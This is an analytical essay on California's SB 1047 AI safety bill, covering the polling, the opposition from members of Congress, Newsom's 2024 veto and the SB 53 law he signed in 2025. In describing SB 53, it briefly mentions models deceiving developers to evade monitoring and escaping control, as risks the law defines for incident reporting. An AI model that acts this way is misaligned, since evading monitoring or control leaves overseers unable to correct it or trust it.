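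The Chamber told The American Prospect that its wording came directly from the bill. That was partly true of the agency, since the Frontier Model Division was still in the text when the poll took place, but legislators had removed it by the time the Chamber was promoting the result before the final votes. Wiener called the poll "the most over the top, manipulative push poll question I've ever seen". A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill was surprised that such a question produced only 46 per cent opposition. The result suggests that many Californians disliked the idea of bureaucrats fining small companies, but SB 1047 was a different proposal.

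### The wording that both sides accepted

After critics objected to AIPI's earlier polls, its executive director, Daniel Colson, wrote new questions with Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center. Astral Codex Ten calls this an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design a test together so that neither can dismiss the result. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* prints the main question in full. The question listed audits, a new state board and lawsuits by the attorney general. It put the opponents' case first and used their better argument, about open-source AI. Support was 62 per cent and opposition 25 per cent.

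Ball's involvement makes the wording more credible, but it could not correct any bias in who answered. AIPI recruited respondents through online panels and weighted them by education, gender, race, survey engagement and 2020 vote, much as it had in July. The university poll is a useful check because its organisers had no position on the bill to promote. It found somewhat lower support (57 per cent) and much lower opposition (15 per cent). USC published that result on 30 September, the day after the veto.

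Among people who gave an opinion, support for the bill was 75 per cent in AIPI's July poll, 72 per cent in its early August poll, 71 per cent in the poll with Ball and 79 per cent in the university poll. In the Chamber's poll it was 38 per cent. So roughly three in four Californians who took a side supported the bill when they heard what it was for.

The same calculation casts doubt on the idea that support grew over the summer. AIPI's figure rose from 59 to 65 per cent between July and early August, but opposition also rose, from 20 to 25 per cent, as the undecided group shrank by about half. AIPI's *Poll* from early August also found about ten points more support for individual provisions than in July, which suggests that its respondents were more willing to give opinions in general.

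That poll also tested several of Anthropic's proposed amendments. Voters preferred to keep the Frontier Model Division by 56 to 16 per cent, to forbid companies from redacting their published safety protocols by 51 to 25, and to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred by 69 to 17. The amendments legislators adopted later that month went against the majority on the first two points and partly on the third. The outcome on whistleblowers matched the majority's view, with 69 per cent wanting broad protection. Hardly anyone can have had a settled view on the Frontier Model Division before a pollster described it, so legislators took little risk in ignoring these answers.

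### How much voters cared

A bill can have a lot of support but almost no salience. Support is which side people take when asked, while salience is how much the issue matters to them when nobody has brought it up, and whether it affects how they vote.

There seems to be no published figure for how many Californians had heard of SB 1047, which would be the simplest measure of salience. Rosenblatt reports that 87 per cent of likely voters had recently heard "a lot" or "some" about AI, but that includes everything from ChatGPT to share prices. AIPI's July poll weakly suggests that opinions on the bill were tentative. Only 22 per cent of respondents were unsure whether they supported it, but 38 per cent were unsure whether their representatives should vote for it, even after reading about its provisions one by one.

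Opinions also changed quickly when respondents learned who was on each side. In the poll that Ball helped to write, the bill's lead was 37 points on the main question, 26 after fuller arguments, and 15 after the pollsters named prominent supporters and critics. The supporters included Elon Musk, and the critics included Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, and London Breed, the mayor of San Francisco. When the names were added, the share of Democrats siding with the bill fell from 61 to 50 per cent, while the share of Republicans barely changed, going from 46 to 47 per cent. The question with the names also restated the arguments, so the names may not account for the whole drop. But it looks as though many Democrats would have followed their party's leaders on this bill.

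The bill's apparent importance to the public depends on whether a poll made people choose between issues. David Binder Research found that 86 per cent of likely voters considered AI safety rules an important priority for California, and 61 per cent a very important one, but respondents did not have to weigh the rules against other issues. In October, two weeks after the veto, the Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC, 2024) asked 1,646 adults to name the most important issue facing Californians. Most named economic conditions, housing costs or homelessness.

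A September poll of 902 Latino voters in California by the Latino Community Foundation (2024), which had endorsed the bill, produced both kinds of answer. The voters' top issues were the cost of living, housing, and jobs and the economy. Yet eight in ten said they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supported regulating AI to make it "safe, secure, and trustworthy", and 75 per cent supported SB 1047, according to Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). Few voters are likely to oppose trustworthy AI, so the eight-in-ten figure is probably a poor guide to how they would vote.

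AIPI's July poll asked a better question about votes: how would respondents react if their state representative supported SB 1047? 38 per cent said they would be more likely to vote for that person, 16 per cent said more likely to vote against, and 47 per cent said it would make no difference. Even these figures probably overstate the effect, because respondents had just answered twelve questions about the bill. Many of the 38 per cent were presumably going to vote for their party's candidate anyway. AIPI itself describes AI as "less salient as a political issue than other topics".

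### Why a large majority may not frighten a governor

A politician who wants votes has to consider how many people would change theirs over a bill. Suppose 60 per cent of voters support it and 20 per cent oppose it. If one supporter in 100 would turn against a governor who vetoed it, a veto loses the governor 0.6 per cent of the electorate. If one opponent in 20 would turn against a governor who signed it, signing loses the governor 1 per cent. The veto is then safer, although supporters outnumber opponents three to one. With those shares, a veto is safer whenever opponents are more than three times as likely as supporters to change their vote over the bill.

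The polls do not show that ordinary opponents of SB 1047 cared that much more than its supporters. Taken at face value, AIPI's figures of 38 and 16 per cent imply that backing the bill would have won votes. In AIPI's *New Poll*, even respondents who worked in the tech industry supported the bill by 64 to 17 per cent, although the margin of error for such a small group is wide.

The people who cared most about stopping the bill were too few to show up in a poll. If all of the 130 or so founders who signed Y Combinator's letter lived in California, they would be about one in 300,000 residents, and a sample of 1,000 would almost certainly miss them. They and their investors could offer a politician money, introductions and public praise, none of which depends on their share of the population. The majority could offer only votes, and most of them were going to vote on prices and housing. Newsom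 could therefore believe the favourable polls and still expect a veto to do him very little political harm.

In August, AIPI tried to make a veto politically riskier for Newsom by reporting that voters would blame him if he vetoed the bill and an AI-enabled catastrophe followed. Voters might well have blamed him, but perhaps only after he had left office.

### Opinion since the veto

Later polls have found majorities for AI regulation in other contexts. In May 2025, when Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI rules as part of a budget bill, Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reported that 59 per cent of voters opposed the ban in a poll of 1,022 people. Republicans opposed it by 50 to 31 per cent. In the same poll, 73 per cent wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI. The Chamber's 2024 poll, which made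 people choose between the two, found a two-to-one preference for federal rules.

In June 2026, The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, published a poll from the Californian district of Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman. It found that 56 per cent of his constituents opposed his efforts to weaken the state's laws on catastrophic AI risk. That is notable in a district that elects a Republican, but the group was fighting his bill at the time and worded its question on the assumption that he wanted to weaken the laws.

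In a July 2026 poll, Massachusetts voters supported rules much like those in SB 1047, including protection for employees who report safety problems, yearly updates to safety plans, and fines of up to $1 million per violation (GBH's *Most Mass voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026)). Nearly 40 per cent of respondents used AI tools several times a week, so support for the rules evidently wasn't limited to people who avoid AI. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, a safety group, told GBH that people felt "a little powerless" about the speed of change and wanted their representatives to act.

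These results are good evidence that support for regulation has lasted. They are much weaker evidence that the issue has become salient, because a voter can want stricter rules for AI and still choose a candidate based on the price of groceries. A question in the 2025 poll comes closest to testing salience. In response, 52 per cent said that the ban on state AI rules made them less likely to support the budget bill, and 15 per cent said more likely. But nobody asked these respondents whether they would stop supporting a member of Congress who voted for the bill.

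## The members of Congress, the governor and the veto

Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from San Jose, joined the fight over SB 1047 on 7 August 2024, the day the Assembly's appropriations committee put the bill on its suspense file. She was her party's senior member on the House science committee, which has jurisdiction over AI. In a letter to Wiener, she admitted that she rarely gave the state legislature her views on its bills (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

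### Lofgren's objections

Lofgren mainly objected that the science of AI safety was too young to support such a law. She wrote that nobody had standard tests for determining with confidence whether a model might cause a critical harm, yet the bill tied liability to guidance that did not yet exist. She thought the bill focused on hypothetical disasters and neglected harms already happening, such as discrimination, deepfakes and lost jobs. She also expected developers to stop publishing open models, and companies to leave California or withhold products there, as Meta had just done with an advanced model in Europe. She liked CalCompute and the whistleblower protections, but asked the legislature to set the bill aside for further study.

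Wiener replied four days later in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), writing that Lofgren's letter was the first he had heard of her concerns. She had said the bill was moving quickly, but he had published an outline 11 months earlier, and the bill had since passed five committees and one floor vote. He listed nine other AI bills then before the legislature, several of which addressed the harms she thought he had neglected, and explained that California usually passes such measures one at a time while Congress tends to bundle them. He also corrected her claim that the "kill switch" would stop entrepreneurs from building on a model because its developer could turn it off at any time. Since June, the shutdown duty had not covered copies outside the developer's control.

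Lofgren and Wiener each had a point about standards. In July, the federal standards agency had released detailed guidance on the misuse of large models, but only as a draft. Wiener argued that a legislature that waited for settled standards would never act. Lofgren's example of Meta keeping a product out of Europe was better evidence than the usual warnings that companies would leave the state, because it had happened. But a company can more easily keep a product out of a foreign market than out of the state where it has its headquarters.

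### The letter to Newsom and Pelosi's statement

On 15 August, Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in the House wrote to Newsom asking him to veto the bill. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* names the others as Nanette Barragán, Ami Bera, Tony Cárdenas, Lou Correa, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna and Scott Peters. They repeated most of Lofgren's objections and saw "very little public safety benefit" in the bill. The appropriations committee amended the bill the same day, so their letter was out of date almost immediately.

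Lofgren and Eshoo tried again on 19 August with a letter to Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas about the amended bill. They argued that the federal government should prevent biological and chemical attacks by controlling the physical equipment needed to make the weapons. They added that a model restricted in California could still be published in another state and downloaded in California (House Science Committee Democrats). Equipment controls are a serious alternative for those weapons, but they would do nothing about cyberattacks, the other main danger the bill addressed. The point about other states was weaker, because the bill would have applied to any developer doing business in California.

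Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, soon issued her own statement against the bill. In a radio interview on 29 August, the morning after the Assembly vote, she called it "as well-intentioned as it is ill-informed", according to KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'*. London Breed, San Francisco's mayor and a long-time ally of Wiener's, wanted more work on the bill before it went ahead.

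Members of Congress seldom comment on California bills, and Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* called the August letter "a rare move". The letter was even more unusual because the bill's author belonged to the signers' own party. Lofgren and Eshoo told Rivas that they had often defended California's laws, such as those on privacy and clean air, against federal preemption, but that the state should defer to Congress in this case.

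In *Setting the Record Straight*, Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice replied that members of Congress who dislike a state law can override it by passing a federal one, and urged them to put their energy into that. By the time of the veto, Lofgren's committee had advanced nine AI bills, but none was comparable in scope to SB 1047 and all had uncertain prospects in the full House. After the veto, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group, took the members at their word and asked them to lead on national protection for AI whistleblowers (MacKenzie, *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*).

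The intervention did not stop the bill in the legislature. Lofgren also lobbied state legislators personally before a key vote, but Rivas voted for the bill nine days after she wrote to him. The intervention probably helped Newsom more. A Democratic governor who vetoes a popular Democratic bill can expect complaints from his own party, and Newsom could now respond that eight House members and Pelosi had opposed it too. Polling had suggested that many Democrats would follow their party's leaders on this bill, so their opposition may also have reassured voters.

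### Where the arguments came from

Some of the bill's supporters believed that the members of Congress were passing on an investor's arguments. An opinion piece in The Guardian, which Encode Justice later reposted, claims that the arguments began with Andreessen Horowitz's campaign against the bill and that Fei-Fei Li, whose start-up the firm had funded, then repeated them in Fortune. The eight House Democrats followed with their letter, which a partner at the firm was the first to publish, and Pelosi cited both Li's article and the letter.

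The last link is on record, since Pelosi praised Li by name in her statement. The partner's early copy of the letter is good evidence that the firm was in contact with somebody involved, but it doesn't show who wrote what. Lofgren and Eshoo themselves told Rivas that their staff constantly talked to venture capitalists, as well as academics, open-source developers and federal agencies.

The evidence that the arguments began with Andreessen Horowitz is mostly that they resemble the firm's. But CalChamber had complained about the shutdown duty in the spring, and Meta about missing standards in June. Lofgren's footnotes cited a Stanford paper on open models and a federal report that advised against restricting them. A shared mistake is better evidence of copying than a shared argument, and the firm, Li and Lofgren all misdescribed the shutdown duty in August. However, CalChamber's alert that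 month was misleading in the same way, so the mistake doesn't identify a single source. The firm probably helped spread these arguments, but by August a member of Congress from Silicon Valley could have heard them from many other sources.

The Guardian piece also suggests financial motives. It reports that Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna had together received more than $4 million from the industry over their careers, nearly $1 million of it from Google. Federal law bars companies from giving directly to candidates, so Google's share must have come from its political action committee and its employees, some of them constituents. The piece adds that Lofgren's daughter is a lawyer at Google, and includes no response from Lofgren. It reports that Pelosi's husband held between $16 million and $80 million in shares and options in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Pelosi's spokesperson replied that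 she owns no stocks herself and is not involved in the trades.

The most widely repeated allegation was that Pelosi opposed the bill to deny Wiener a victory. Many people expected him to run for her seat when she retired, perhaps against her daughter Christine. Pelosi told KQED that those making the claim "don't know what they're talking about" and that her objection had nothing to do with elections. By August 2026, Wiener was running for the House against Connie Chan, and Pelosi was backing Chan, according to *Fake Outrage Season Is Here* (2026) by GrowSF, a group that favours Wiener. Pelosi evidently preferred another successor by then, but that doesn't establish why she opposed a bill two years earlier. She also had a simpler reason to oppose it, because she represented a city full of AI companies.

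### Who reached the governor

Newsom had until 30 September to sign or veto the bill. Wiener told KQED he had made the August amendments largely to improve the bill's chances with legislators and the governor in a year with a huge budget deficit. He expected Newsom to listen to both sides. But after the veto, he said the governor's office had never engaged with his own while the bill was moving through the legislature, according to KQED's *California Blinks*.

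Supporters reached Newsom mostly through public appeals. Hinton and Bengio urged him to sign. ParentsTogether Action (2024) addressed him "as a parent yourself" and compared AI with social media, where parents had been left to clean up after the damage was done. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reported that more than a hundred people from Hollywood, including the producer Shonda Rhimes and the actor Mark Hamill, made the same request in the last week before the veto. The director J.J. Abrams and Fran Drescher, the president of SAG-AFTRA, also joined the appeal.

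Some opponents had known Newsom for years. Ron Conway, an early investor in many technology companies, had backed both Newsom and Wiener in San Francisco politics. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* says that Conway gave $200,000 to Newsom's campaign against the 2021 recall and helped rally the technology industry behind it. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* reports that Conway lobbied hard against SB 1047. It also alleges that he was "seemingly threatening to ruin Wiener's career over it", but gives no details. After the veto, Conway promised to work with Newsom on a "responsible" framework for AI safety.

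Conway's financial interest is hard to work out. Transformer lists his stakes in OpenAI, which opposed the bill, and Anthropic, which leaned towards supporting it. Alexander, who attributes the veto largely to people like Conway, admits he doesn't fully understand why Conway cared so much. Reid Hoffman, a major Democratic donor, and Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, were also influential opponents of the bill. Andreessen Horowitz, which had little goodwill among Democrats, hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist close to Newsom.

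In mid-September, Newsom appeared at Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce, and listened backstage as two leading figures in AI argued over whether he should sign the bill. He said it had "created its own weather system" and was one of the rare bills where the answer depended on "who the last person on the call was" (Los Angeles Times). If he meant it, private access mattered a great deal that month, because a donor with his number could try to be the last person on the call, while the thousands of Californians who rang his office spoke to his staff.

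Newsom's host on stage at Dreamforce was Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive and godfather to Newsom's oldest child. Google's founders had attended Newsom's wedding in 2008. Newsom had also run a business, and he went into politics partly because he was annoyed by a rule that made him install a mop sink in his carpeted wine shop. He told the audience that he wanted to keep California's "dominance" in technology but also felt responsible for addressing the more extreme concerns about AI.

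The state's budget gave Newsom another reason to listen to the industry. California depends heavily on income tax from wealthy residents, so booms and slumps in technology can swing the budget between large surpluses and large deficits. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, thought he was unlikely to sign a bill with so much organised local opposition from the industry behind those swings. *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024) quotes her and calls the veto one of his least surprising moves of the year.

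### The argument about size

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, a day before the deadline. In his veto message, printed in full in the California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2024), he began by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, then made three main objections.

Newsom first objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, he wrote, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". The best case for this comes from biology, where even a small model trained on genetic data could help someone design a pathogen. For this reason, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. SB 1047's $100 million minimum would have excluded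 a cheap biological model.

Alexander doubted that anyone held Newsom's view. Opponents had spent months demanding that the bill spare small developers, and its backers had agreed. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, pointed out that Newsom had worried about the bill's "chilling effect" only weeks earlier. Lowering the threshold would surely have made the industry fight harder.

Alexander was exaggerating slightly. In their letter to Rivas, copied to Newsom, Lofgren and Eshoo warned that a few giant firms might capture rules written only for them, and suggested finding ways for small firms to meet the same requirements. The stronger criticism is that an incomplete safeguard is usually better than none. If small biological models are dangerous, California needed a second law to cover them, and vetoing the bill on large models did not provide one.

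### The argument about use

Newsom's second objection was that the bill ignored how people use AI. He wrote that it did not consider whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. The bill's requirements would apply in full to a large model that answers customers' questions about refunds, but not at all to a small one that helps run an electrical grid.

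This was close to the industry's own case. The coalition of trade groups had argued in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) that the bill's fundamental problem was regulating "model development instead of misuse". Bailey (2024) gives perhaps the best defence of this argument in *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047*. He argues that rules for a general-purpose technology slow down everything people do with it, including drug discovery and the treatment of rare diseases, and that people die because of such delays too. He compares the bill to punishing carmakers for accidents.

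The comparison helps Newsom less than it seems to, because carmakers are liable for defective designs and must meet federal safety standards before they sell a car. Newsom relied on those standards the day before, when he vetoed another of Wiener's bills, which would have required speed warnings in new cars.

Regulating use works well when the user is a bank or a hospital that the state can inspect and fine, but it works badly against the dangers SB 1047 addressed. Alexander asks what would happen if terrorists retrained an open-weight model to help them build a weapon, since they would be unlikely to follow California's rules on high-risk uses. The developer may be the last law-abiding party with a chance to prevent the attack. Mowshowitz added that the bill's test was whether a model was safe to release, and that it did not restrict what people used the model for after that.

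Rules on use would not necessarily be lighter for business either. Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, warned that they could burden everyone who uses AI. He cited an existing rule, stemming from one of Newsom's own executive orders, that requires companies seeking state contracts to document all their uses of generative AI.

### The argument about evidence

Newsom's third objection was that the bill was not based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", meaning a study of how AI's abilities were developing. He preferred to build on work by the federal AI Safety Institute and on his own agencies' studies of threats to infrastructure. Lofgren had made a stronger version of this argument. It has some force, because a law written around immature tests can require companies to use the wrong ones. Anthropic had raised the same worry in July.

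In his office's statement *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener called the suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd". In his August reply to Lofgren, he had pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic listed help with biological and similar weapons among the possible dangers of their own models. He had also quoted an expert who had tested one model intensively and thought such tools had gone from useless to "quite good" in a year. This was evidence of a growing capability, though not of a catastrophe, since nobody could have produced evidence of one before it happened.

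The final bill also addressed much of the worry about immature tests. It required companies to take reasonable care, a standard that changes as knowledge improves, and let each company choose its own tests. The testing and incident reports would have supplied some of the evidence Newsom wanted. He agreed in his veto message that California could not wait for a major catastrophe and that "safety protocols must be adopted", which was SB 1047's main requirement.

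Newsom also rejected some of the opponents' arguments. He disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve, and wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress failed to act. Lofgren praised the veto that day and repeated that the federal government should handle the issue (House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024)). OpenAI had taken the same position in August. The opponents got the veto they wanted, but Newsom had now committed himself in writing to some kind of law, and he announced a group of experts, including Li, to help draft it.

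### His other technology bills

Newsom signed 17 AI bills that season, so he was willing to regulate the industry in some ways. The most useful comparison is SB 976, which limits addictive social media feeds for minors and restricts the notifications sent to their phones at night and during school hours. The Chamber of Progress and NetChoice opposed both SB 976 and SB 1047, but he signed SB 976. The table compares it with some of his other 2024 decisions, using information from the State Senate's file, the Los Angeles Times and Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group.

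| Measure | Decision | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| SB 976, limits on addictive feeds for minors | Signed | Technology trade groups opposed it |
| Bills against deceptive deepfakes in elections | Signed, some on stage at Dreamforce | Newsom had been angered by a doctored video of Kamala Harris that Musk shared |
| Human operators in heavy driverless trucks | Vetoed for the second year running | The Teamsters union backed it; Newsom said he had offered amendments |
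| A bill to make opting out of data collection easier | Vetoed | His own privacy agency had co-sponsored it |
| SB 892, standards for the state's purchases of automated decision systems | Vetoed | He cited cost and disruption to existing work |
| SB 1047 | Vetoed | He cited size, use and evidence |

Newsom also took part in a deal replacing the bill that would have made Google and Meta pay for news. Google and the state agreed to provide $250 million over five years, a fraction of what the companies might have owed under the bill.

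Newsom signed SB 976, which limited social media feeds, so he did not simply do whatever technology companies asked. But that bill mainly affected a few large social media companies, while SB 1047 alarmed investors and founders across the AI industry, including some of Newsom's donors. Both bills served a diffuse interest, but only SB 976 dealt with a harm that voters could already see at home. Millions of parents have watched a child struggle to put down a phone, and Newsom has four children himself.

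### Why he vetoed it

Many supporters blamed the veto on money. Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) called it the result of an industry pressure campaign, and Alexander and Transformer agreed. The circumstantial case is good. Newsom had rich friends and donors who opposed the bill, and the objection about use echoed their coalition's letter. But donors also give to politicians who already agree with them, so the same facts would exist even if they had not changed his mind. Nobody has shown that a donor promised Newsom anything or threatened him over SB 1047.

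Newsom's convictions explain more of his record. Jim Wunderman, head of the Bay Area Council, a business group that opposed the bill, said Newsom was "trying to push AI forward" and thought SB 1047 would slow it down. That fits Newsom's years of enthusiasm for new technology and his two vetoes of the driverless truck bill, which a powerful union wanted. It also fits his signing of SB 976, since limiting children's feeds does little to hold back a new industry.

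The political scientist Thad Kousser offered KQED a third explanation. Newsom and his advisers couldn't predict how the bill would affect the AI industry, so when many people in the industry called the bill dangerous, a veto may have looked safer. This makes sense for a governor who worries about blame, because reporters are more likely to cover a company leaving the state than a slightly higher risk of disaster.

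It is less clear that a veto was safer for the public. Suppose the bill had a one in ten chance of driving away $1 billion of investment, an expected loss of $100 million. If a year without the law raised the chance of a $100 billion disaster by one in 10,000, the delay would add $10 million in expected harm, and a veto would be the cautious choice. If it raised the chance by one in 500, the delay would add $200 million, and signing the bill would be the cautious choice. Newsom was uncertain about both the investment loss and the disaster risk, and the industry's warnings were mostly about the investment loss.

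National ambition is the hardest motive to test. Catie Stewart, a consultant who used to work for Wiener, said that anyone considering a run for president in the next four to eight years would be frightened of angering so many technology donors. But a candidate also needs votes, and the bill polled well nationally. Kousser thought Newsom was considering how people would judge him in five or ten years, which could have been a reason to sign or to veto. Ambition would favour a veto only if Newsom thought donors would remember his decision longer than voters would, though that was a reasonable expectation because AI mattered little to most voters in 2024.

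The best clue to Newsom's motives is what he did before September. He proposed amendments to the truck bill but, if Wiener's account is right, none to SB 1047. If he thought the bill missed dangerous small models, he could have asked for a clause about them. His silence suggests that he didn't want this kind of law in any form that year, so his objection about size is hard to take at face value. Most likely, he already disliked the idea of regulating AI development, uncertainty made him more cautious, and the people he heard from most easily gave him no reason to reconsider.

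The veto was also unusual, because Newsom did not reject bills on policy grounds very often. CalMatters cites an analysis by the lobbyist Chris Micheli that attributed 27 per cent of Newsom's 189 vetoes that year to policy disagreements. That is about 51 bills, or one in 24 of those that reached him, while he vetoed about one in six overall. Still, a bill with this much organised opposition was always at greater risk than average.

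### Why nobody overrode him

The bill had passed the Senate with enough votes for an override, but its Assembly vote was six short of the 54 an override required. Six of the 15 members who had not voted in August could have made up the difference, but they would have had to defy the governor over a bill on which they had avoided taking a side.

California last enacted a bill over a governor's veto in 1979, when it restricted insurance sales by bank holding companies. According to Micheli, this was the second override in 11 days. By 1980, legislators feared Governor Jerry Brown so little that a reporter compared his veto to a "popgun", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California Politics* (2021). The rules have not changed since, so legislators' later reluctance to override vetoes is a matter of habit and party loyalty.

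Another of Wiener's bills shows how strong that habit is. It would have licensed the middlemen who negotiate drug prices, and it passed the Assembly 70 to 0 and the Senate 38 to 2. Newsom vetoed it the day before he vetoed SB 1047. The pharmacists who sponsored the bill asked for an override. Wiener said the legislature should be willing to override vetoes "from time to time", but he didn't call for it to override this one.

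## SB 53 and the later California laws

Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's second attempt at a frontier AI law, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The two bills had the same author, shared two sponsors, faced many of the same opponents and went to the same governor. They are the closest thing in the fight to a controlled comparison, though a rough one, because the bill, the technology and national politics had all changed in between.

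### The governor's experts

On the day of the veto, the Office of the Governor of California (2024) named the academics who would help the state design better rules, and Newsom told state agencies to expand their study of catastrophic risks. Three people led what became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. One was Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had publicly opposed SB 1047, so the industry could hardly dismiss the group as alarmist. The others were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court who ran the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of Berkeley's computing college. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) released the group's final report on 17 June 2025.

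The group mainly argued that the public and the state know much less about frontier models than the companies that build them do. It compared this with the tobacco industry, which had hidden what it knew about smoking and cancer. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) shows that Wiener turned much of the report, but not all of it, into law.

The group wanted companies to disclose how they assess and reduce risks, and SB 53 requires this of the largest ones. It also wanted an accident reporting system that was mandatory for developers and voluntary for everyone else, and SB 53 created one. It suggested protecting whistleblowers who report dangerous conduct that breaks no law, which SB 53 does only for some employees.

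SB 53 departs from the report on two other points. The group stressed independent evaluation of companies' safety practices, while the law only requires companies to describe how they use outside evaluators. The group also warned against using company size to decide who is covered, because small firms such as China's DeepSeek can build powerful models, but SB 53 applies its main duties only to companies with large revenues.

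### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as enacted, applies to "frontier developers", who have trained or started to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. Any later fine-tuning by the developer counts towards the total. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, together with its affiliates.

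The law concerns "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

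Every large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it handles these risks. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what it does then, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risk that a model used inside the company will get around its controls. The law does not specify what level of ability counts as dangerous or which precautions are adequate, but a company must follow the framework it publishes. It can change the framework at any time, but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

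Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. Smaller developers have to give only basic details, such as a contact address, the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A company meets the requirement if it already publishes this information in a system card, the technical document that usually accompanies a new model.

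A model may pose some dangers long before release, while only the company's own staff are using it. Large developers must therefore send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. Developers of any size must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

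Frontier developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. SB 53 defines these incidents narrowly. Developers have to report the theft of a model's weights only if someone is killed or physically injured as a result, whereas SB 1047 would have made the theft itself reportable. SB 53 does cover a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, provided that the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

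The new whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, even if the company has broken no law. If a worker sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Other employees can still report breaches of SB 53 under California's general whistleblower law, but that law does not clearly protect someone who reports a danger that breaks no law.

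SB 53 kept CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster, as a plan. A group of fourteen unpaid members, including three labour representatives, would design it and report by January 2027, but only if the legislature funds the work. The group must try to place the cluster within the University of California.

A large developer that breaks the disclosure, reporting or honesty rules, or its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so smaller frontier developers face no fine under the act for breaching their duties.

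### What the backers gave up

The table compares SB 53 with the version of SB 1047 that Newsom vetoed.

| Provision | SB 1047, 2024 | SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million in computing costs | 10^26 FLOP and over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Central duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
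| Shutdown | Required for models the developer controls | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid safety advisers | Employees who work on these risks |
| Cloud companies | Must check certain customers | No duties |
| Changing the thresholds | A new state board could adjust the computing threshold | The Department of Technology can only advise legislators |
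| Fines | Up to 10 per cent of the model's computing cost, then 30 per cent, after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, with no harm needed |
| Court orders | The attorney general could seek one for any violation | Mentioned only for whistleblower cases |
| CalCompute | A planning group, if funded | A planning group, if funded |

SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect because the state can fine a company before anything has gone wrong. But the fines are small. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for a large developer, takes in enough to cover a $1 million fine in under 18 hours.

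Suppose a company's framework promises a safety test that costs $3 million. If the company cared only about money, it would skip the test even if it were certain to be fined, because the maximum fine for one violation is less than the cost of the test. It could also avoid the fine by removing the promise from its framework and publishing a reason. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general ask a court to order the test if reasonable care required it. In practice, a company might keep its promise under SB 53 because publicly breaking it would embarrass the company with customers, staff and regulators, and the law depends heavily on that pressure.

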